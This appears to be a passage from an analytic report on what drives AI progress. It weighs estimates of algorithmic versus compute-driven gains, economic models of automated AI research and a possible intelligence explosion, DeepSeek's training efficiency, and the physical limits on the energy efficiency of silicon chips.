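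The law did well when Hoffmann's team tested it on a much larger model. In one of their three methods, the largest training run used 3×10²¹ FLOP. From such runs, they predicted that DeepMind's Gopher, which had used almost 200 times as much compute, should have been about a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. That smaller model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The team cautions that these were its only two comparable runs at that scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the team's main results barely change under three ways of counting the models' parameters, which differ by up to 15%. Scaling laws in general have a weaker record. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when researchers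 fit them to small models.

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know what the model could do. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims: that error falls as a power of compute, and that new abilities appear as error falls. Experiments can refute the claim about error, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the claim about abilities untestable because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when.

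### How researchers divide the credit

Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same amount of compute, so the gain came from using that compute better. Researchers count such gains as algorithmic progress and compare them with the growth in compute on a log scale. In practice, their figures for algorithmic progress also include gains from better training data.

Katja Grace's 2013 study, the oldest comparison in this literature, covered other kinds of software: chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports her finding that, over several decades, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace thought this range optimistic because people tend to study and measure problems that are progressing quickly.

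The standard historical estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency each year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Compute grew about ten-million-fold, so it accounted for 62% of the combined gain on a log scale.

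The study's method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors calls this assumption clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the analysis cannot separate the effects of the two on their scores. Parker Whitfill, whose criticism the article discusses, calculated that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimates.

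Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two causes. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. Models of one generation share a training recipe, so their scores differ mainly because of compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds 0.39 to the score. Compute alone would have had to grow about 500-fold to lift GPT-4 to GPT-5's level.

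The best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year. Better algorithms and data supplied about 0.30 of that, equivalent to cutting the required compute sixfold each year. The other 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to its measured growth. The split depends heavily on k, the gain in score from a given increase in compute, because a lower k means algorithms must explain more of the rise. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 models gives a fourfold yearly gain from algorithms, while LLaMA 3.1 models give a twentyfold gain. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

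MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It fits a trend line to the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This rate applies to matching a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A follower can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Making DistilBERT required training the larger model first, so the 3% leaves out most of the compute behind the result.

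Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year. This includes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and reason. The last column of the table gives compute's share of progress, measured on a log scale, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute's share |
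|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Models from 2012 to 2023, without post-training | 2.8-fold | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 47% (29% to 100%) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 41% (29% to 70%) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16-fold to 60-fold | Does not apply |

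An even split between compute and software is therefore a reasonable working assumption, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses it for recent progress. But the ranges are so wide that the data can hardly rule out a 30/70 split in either direction.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

All these shares rest on the assumption that compute and algorithms are separate causes. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by rebuilding older language models and adding inventions from the past decade. On small models, the changes they tested together cut the compute requirement 7.9-fold. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7-fold, so the inventions partly duplicate one another. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total stayed below 100-fold, far less than 22,000-fold.

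Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers made the models larger. The LSTM was the leading design for language models before developers switched to the transformer after 2017. To reach a fairly high loss, which small models can do, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. It needed 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. Each comparison used the same two designs, and the transformer's advantage grew because its loss falls faster as compute rises.

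Extending these curves to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute between model size and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes together | 2.6-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and both bring larger gains at larger scale. The 2024 study of language models found the same pattern for Chinchilla's way of dividing compute, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for one the size of Google's PaLM.

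So part of the measured algorithmic progress is really growth in compute. In Gundlach's calculation, a developer who uses a modern transformer and raises compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend, appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency over the LSTM without inventing anything. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the developer's efficiency does not improve. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new algorithms raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

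The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla's successors, and Epoch AI objects to projecting about five orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the total a great deal, although the two leading changes still account for most of it when Gundlach's team varies the difference in slopes by 25%. Epoch AI's earlier *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* does support the idea that gains from algorithms depend on scale. It put the transformer's benefit at 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale and noted that some other improvements didn't help small models, or even harmed them.

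Epoch AI thinks better data may matter more than new algorithms. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them, pay specialists for new material and have models write some of it. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times their total, and better data might explain the difference. Gains from data still can't be cleanly separated from gains from compute, because models that write or filter training text also use compute, which the count for the final training run omits.

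### Would slower hardware have meant slower AI?

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been if computing costs had fallen half as much. The estimates above allow a rough calculation of the direct effect of this smaller fall.

Suppose computing speed per dollar grew 41% a year for ten years, or about 31-fold in total. Half that progress on a log scale would be a 5.6-fold gain. Developers who spent the same money would then end the decade with 5.6 times less compute, which would lower the capability score by 0.29 at Ho and colleagues' average k. The best models gain that much in about six months. Half the progress could also mean half the fall in cost. A 31-fold gain cuts the cost of computing by 97%, and half of that is a 48% cut, which roughly doubles the computing speed a dollar buys. The delay would then be about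 ten months instead of six.

Both delays are surprisingly short because spending drove most of the growth in training compute, and the calculation unrealistically leaves spending unchanged. Companies raised their budgets because larger models kept giving useful results at prices they could afford. With more expensive computing, the early results would have come later or looked less worth funding. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers would also have gained less from the transformer. Six months is best read as a minimum, and the indirect effects could easily be larger.

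### GPT-5 and the turn to reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-5 is hard to explain if capability follows training compute. Epoch AI believes it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and GPT-4.5 only 2.09. At their average k, that difference would require 28 times as much compute.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 somewhat overstates GPT-5's progress, because GPT-4.5 was already behind OpenAI's earlier o1, which scores 2.28, when it appeared. Unlike GPT-4.5, o1 is a reasoning model, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 scores only 0.14 higher than o3, the best of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

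One explanation is that developers moved compute elsewhere. Reinforcement learning cannot fully explain this, because its FLOP are included in the training total, and GPT-5's total was probably lower. Inference is a better explanation, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and training totals exclude the compute used to generate them. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses OpenAI's charts for o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics contest rises smoothly with compute used both in training and while answering. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain again requires several times more compute than the last.

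Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning helped as much as using ten times more compute in the earlier, text-predicting stage of training. At the average k, that is 0.39 points, or about 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rest would have to come from better data and other improvements. This division is rough because the value of reasoning varies by task and Ho's team estimated k from models that don't reason in this way.

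The same change may explain why progress sped up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same score, rose by 14 points per year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for earlier models. Training compute did not start growing twice as fast, so something else must have contributed. But Ho and colleagues found that the date that best divides the record into a slow and a fast period is April 2024, months before the first reasoning model. Their method also finds an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that contain none. The faster growth since 2024 is probably real, because the length of tasks that models can complete also began growing faster, by a similar factor, but its start date is too uncertain to identify a cause.

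Training compute has therefore become a poorer guide to what a new model can do. This only somewhat weakens the broader case that compute drives progress, because reasoning models need a lot of compute for inference. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and it thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Hooker's case against relying on scale

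The AI researcher Sara Hooker thinks developers and governments put too much faith in compute. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) criticises rules that impose extra duties on any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. She grants that scale has brought persuasive gains, but thinks it appeals to companies partly because proposing a bigger model is safer in company planning than proposing an untried idea.

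Hooker's main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Aya 23 beats BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits cleaner data, distillation, training models to follow instructions, and access to search and other tools, which add little training compute. She also considers deep neural networks wasteful, because much of a large model's extra capacity goes into learning rare patterns, and she expects the next large gain in efficiency to come from a different architecture. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, extends the argument from regulation to AI research as a whole.

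Parameter counts are weak evidence about compute, however. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used the same amount of training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now train small models on far more text than would be optimal under the scaling law, because small models are cheaper to run. A fair test compares models trained with the same compute, and the result still supports Hooker. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, although both used the same training compute.

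Hooker's examples also compare new small models with old large ones. This shows that methods have improved, but not whether more compute would help a developer who already has the new methods. Within each LLaMA generation, where the methods stay the same, capability rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. Some small models are also good because they were distilled from large ones, which someone first had to pay to train. Developers kept scaling up in any case. When Hooker wrote, no model in use had passed the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, Grok 4 had used about five times that much.

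Hooker is more convincing when she says that nobody can reliably predict which abilities a given amount of compute will produce. Average scores across many tests are fairly predictable, and Ho and colleagues' score explains 85% of the variation in the (log) length of task that models can complete. But when they extended the trend from September 2024, it slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and the score sometimes predicts individual skills badly, such as fixing real software. The timing of transformative AI depends on particular abilities, such as running a research project, and an average score might not show whether models have them.

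## Could AI keep advancing if compute stopped growing?

AI would probably keep advancing if compute stopped growing, but far more slowly, unless AI systems could take over most of the research. No leading developer has had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from economic models of research, whose results depend on whether extra researchers, human or automated, can make up for a lack of compute for experiments.

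### Three claims about needing compute

Debates about whether AI needs more compute often mix up three claims:

- AI could not have reached its present abilities without the past growth in compute.
- AI cannot advance further without further growth in compute.
- Today's stock of compute is already enough for transformative AI.

Someone can consistently believe that AI needed growing compute to get this far and that it could keep advancing without more. Suppose developers had to train very large models to get an AI that can write and test research code. They could then run many copies of it on chips they already own to search for better algorithms. McCarthy rejected even the claim about the past, because he thought a good enough program could run on the computers of 1976.

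AI could keep improving on today's stock of compute without becoming transformative, because the improvements might run out first. Even if the stock is enough in principle, more compute could bring transformative AI sooner by letting researchers try more ideas. Human learning is one reason to think the stock is enough. By the estimate behind Cotra's lifetime anchor, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32, a 500th of the estimate for training Grok 4. But evolution has already shaped the brain a child starts with, and nobody knows how to train a model that efficiently.

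### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when far more compute is available than advanced AI needs, so developers can immediately use a software advance at scale. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined how this would affect the speed of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The paper started from a common version of the hardware argument, in which the software probably follows within two decades of cheap, brain-scale processing power and human-level AI arrives before 2060.

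It is doubtful that hardware growth translates into comparable software progress. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his talk, Sandberg (2010) notes that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 and a 20-fold increase in the number of computer scientists had not made machines comparably more intelligent. He suspected that research has to happen in sequence, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Ten thousand people working for one year therefore probably cannot match a thousand working for ten.

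If hardware is the main limit on AI, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and further growth will be only about as fast as hardware improvement. If software is the main limit, hardware will keep improving after it is powerful enough. Suppose a machine that can run exactly one human-level AI is available 20 years before the software. If price-performance doubles every two years, a machine of the same cost could run 1,024 copies by the time the software arrives. More hardware growth before the breakthrough therefore makes the change after it more abrupt. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive late but gradually. He also raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

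Modern training makes the two cases less distinct. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so when training ends, the developer has enough compute to run many copies. A cluster that performs 6×10¹⁹ operations per second, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, could in principle run six million copies of a model that needs 10¹³ operations per second. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. An abrupt change is therefore possible even if hardware was the obstacle until then.

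Shulman and Sandberg's argument also depends on software remaining stuck while hardware improves. If researchers find new algorithms by running experiments, cheaper hardware helps them find those algorithms sooner, as well as adding to the overhang. So a very large overhang could build up only if experiments do little to reveal the missing ideas.

### How much compute research uses

Experiments take up most of AI companies' development compute. Researchers train small models to compare designs, then larger ones to check that a gain survives at scale. They also use models to generate training data. In an Epoch AI study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on the final training runs for their released models.

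| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of training compute, assuming that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour and reaches 15% to 35% of its peak speed in the main stage of training. The final runs' share of spending is especially uncertain for MiniMax because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%. For all three developers, final runs probably account for a larger share of the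 FLOP performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

A company whose compute stopped growing could still enlarge its final training runs for a while by taking chips away from research. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, moving all of its research chips to final runs would make those runs about ten times larger. That is less than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year, and the move would leave no compute for finding better algorithms.

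AI systems that do research also need compute to run. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Some models of AI progress include only the compute used to run AI systems that do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, explicitly leaves open whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments could prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion.

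### A formula for research output

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common one for AI research is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the labour of people or AI systems. γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

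Suppose K stays at 1 while automation raises L from 1 to 100, and the two have equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, both powers inside the brackets are −1, so F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. At an elasticity of 1, F is the square root of 100, or 10. At an elasticity of 2, F is (0.5 + 0.5×10)², or about 30.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, equal weights | Output, compute weight of 2/3 | Most that unlimited labour could give, equal weights |
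|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 16 | No limit |

The higher weight in the third column comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of what leading laboratories spend on compute and researchers. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%.

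Their figures also give a rough estimate of how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing and AI did none of the research. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. At an elasticity of 1, research effort grew by (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15 a year, so algorithmic efficiency grew 0.96 times as fast as effort. If compute froze while staff kept growing at the same rate, effort would grow by 0.28 a year and algorithmic efficiency eventually by 0.27, which is 31% a year instead of threefold.

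Training compute would have stopped growing too, so effective compute would also rise by 31% a year. It now rises about 15-fold a year, assuming training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. On a log scale, progress would be a tenth as fast as it is now. It would be slower still if the elasticity were below 1, because the extra staff would run out of useful experiments.

### When automated research can speed itself up

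The answer changes if AI can do the researchers' work, because better algorithms then supply more labour without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the growth of algorithm quality A by

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. If φ is below 1, each further proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. Once AI can replace a researcher, the number of copies that fixed hardware can run rises in proportion to A.

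If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates when φ + λ > 1. If it is exactly 1, growth accelerates when φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. If it is below 1, scarce compute caps F, and growth can accelerate only if φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

When φ is below 1, researchers usually combine these terms into the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ). If compute is plentiful or the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

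At an elasticity of 1, however, r must be multiplied by labour's weight. With a weight of one third, the estimates drop to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows. With equal weights they are 0.6 to 0.95, and progress still slows. The data are also poor, because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort partly by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas that language modelling borrowed from computer vision. Correcting for this might raise the estimates.

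### Why one dataset gives two opposite elasticities

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will use much more compute per researcher. Measuring K as the raw amount of research compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58. They then measured K as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and found −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

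A simplified example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. Compute per researcher has changed by the square of the price change, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest models also grew to need 100 times as much compute. The company can run the same number of full-size experiments per researcher as before, although each one costs ten times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed despite the large change in their relative price, so the elasticity is zero.

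There are only 27 yearly observations, and the figures for research compute are guesses. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI imply that it used about nine times as much for research as for training. An error in this ratio would not matter if it were constant, because the method uses only changes, but the ratio may well have shifted over a decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that their low estimate could be badly wrong if it did, because their assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant.

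The high estimate is also shaky. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which would make compute and labour mild complements. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should also have left the estimate unchanged, but it did not. On balance, the study is slightly stronger evidence of bottlenecks than its two opposite headline numbers suggest, but it cannot settle the question.

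### Davidson's case for progress without new hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson, whose earlier model included AI speeding up its own development, then addressed the objection that limited compute would block such an explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

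The objection relies on estimates from the rest of the economy, such as an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, with labour and compute weighted equally, unlimited labour could make research only five or six times faster. Davidson finds this hard to believe, because the limit would apply even to trillions of researchers far more intelligent than any person. They could stop failing experiments early, choose better ones and make every part of the software more efficient, while factories offer fewer such opportunities.

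He also points out that the economic estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research might raise it by many factors of ten. The estimates count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates made over longer periods are closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input.

His most interesting reply is that the number of full-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments well below full size. The evidence is weaker for the leading companies, which own a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute budget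 grew 3.7-fold a year and each dollar bought more compute, so the number of full-size runs it could afford may not have fallen.

Davidson thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. A hundredfold increase in labour makes research six times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and ten times faster at 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, research becomes 20 times faster at 0.83 and 316 times faster at 1. Limited compute would therefore slow research only a little at first, but much more later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Forethought's simulations, which also hold compute constant, suggest that overall AI progress in the year after automation could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but not 30 times without a major paradigm change.

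Davidson thinks the returns to research are comfortably high enough for AI progress to accelerate if the elasticity of substitution is 1, but Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for compute makes them too low. They therefore disagree about returns as well as substitution, so evidence on the elasticity alone would not resolve their dispute.

### The case that experiments need scale

The opposing case starts from what past algorithms needed. Since most of the measured gains came from inventions that work best in large training runs, Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the idea with an extreme formula:

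C = min(A, T) × T

In a model where capability depends on algorithm quality and training compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 while compute stays at 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute, even if an automated laboratory invents them.

Past algorithmic advances may have helped large training runs most because developers kept making their runs larger and had little reason to look for anything else. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with fixed compute would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach's results are based on algorithms found while compute was growing rapidly, so they may not apply to those that researchers would find if it stopped growing.

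Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. Researchers could also check how often gains in small models carry over to large ones. A decisive test would require a training run at the scale of the largest models, which very few organisations can afford.

### What DeepSeek's efficiency depended on

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became the best-known example of getting better performance from less compute when it released its V3 model in December 2024. The company put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4, but V3 scored higher than that model on common tests of mathematics and coding.

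GPT-4 was released 21 months before DeepSeek-V3. Historically, the compute language models need to reach a given performance has fallen an estimated 2.8-fold a year, which would mean a sixfold drop over that period. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but its compute saving was not a sudden break from it.

The $5.6 million also leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek noted. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. That still excludes the cost of earlier research by others. V3 is a transformer that activates only part of its network for each token, and Google researchers had developed both ideas in large experiments. DeepSeek added its own inventions, including a way to reduce the memory a model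 needs during long conversations, but others had already shown that such models were worth building.

Followers can also save compute by distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. This does not show how much DeepSeek's V3 benefited from other companies' models. Companies that learn from leaders should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion.

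V3 is therefore mainly an example of catching up. Testing whether progress needs more compute would require a leading developer whose total compute stayed flat. GPT-5 does not provide that test, even though its training run was probably smaller, because OpenAI was rapidly expanding its total compute at the time.

### Are today's feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate with human labour and training compute held fixed. In their model this happens if

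return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and algorithmic progress in natural logarithms. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. A regression across models gives 6.5 index points per unit of algorithmic progress. Each additional index point therefore requires research effort to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

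When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. The engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and research as a whole gains less than an individual engineer does because labour is only one of the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

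That conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still grew threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported 9% would then be above the threshold, if the engineers' estimate were accurate. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

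Experiments with AI agents point to a more immediate limit. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their first improvements cost little, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. At least on this task, a shortage of ideas limited the agents before their compute budget did.

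## How long can compute keep growing, and what would a slowdown delay?

The compute that developers use for AI can probably keep growing several-fold a year until about 2030. Growth will then most likely slow, because training runs cannot keep getting longer and companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets. Silicon chips may have room to improve into the 2040s. The effect of a slowdown on AI is harder to estimate. In one model, a slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks by four to seven years, but the relationship the model relies on has changed since 2024.

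### How efficient can silicon chips become?

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the energy needed for each operation limits how much computing a power station can support. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how low that energy could go for chips of the present kind. Their formula adds the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

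energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, and each transistor charges one wire. Q is the heat from one transistor switching once, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage.

Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least a few times 10⁻²¹ joules, which is called the Landauer limit. A transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times as much to store the bit reliably. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation, though control circuits could raise that number to 3,000. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink, and the voltage might fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. Leakage adds almost nothing in the best modern designs.

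Drawing random values from such ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4×10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for roughly a 200-fold improvement.

The energy efficiency of GPUs used in AI grew about 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would use up the 200-fold gain around 2044. The 200-fold estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, and a change of one standard deviation either way moves the date to 2037 or 2050. At the faster rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit speed and power, chips would reach the limit in about 2034, but those rates include one-off gains from Tensor Cores and lower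 precision.

Electricity also limits how far the price of computing can fall. Running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. At the estimated limit of energy efficiency, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10²² 16-bit operations. The 10³⁵ FLOP in the simplified version of Cotra's forecast would then cost about $10 trillion in electricity, or $600 billion if developers could train entirely with 4-bit numbers. The limit therefore matters for forecasts with very large compute requirements but hardly affects forecasts for the next ten years.

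Ho and colleagues exclude designs that could escape the limit, such as reversible computing, which recovers energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. They also count mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Computations that move a lot of data to and from memory may therefore have less room to improve than the 200-fold estimate implies.

Reaching a physical limit also takes research, and the research has become more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of transistor density into two factors:

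growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

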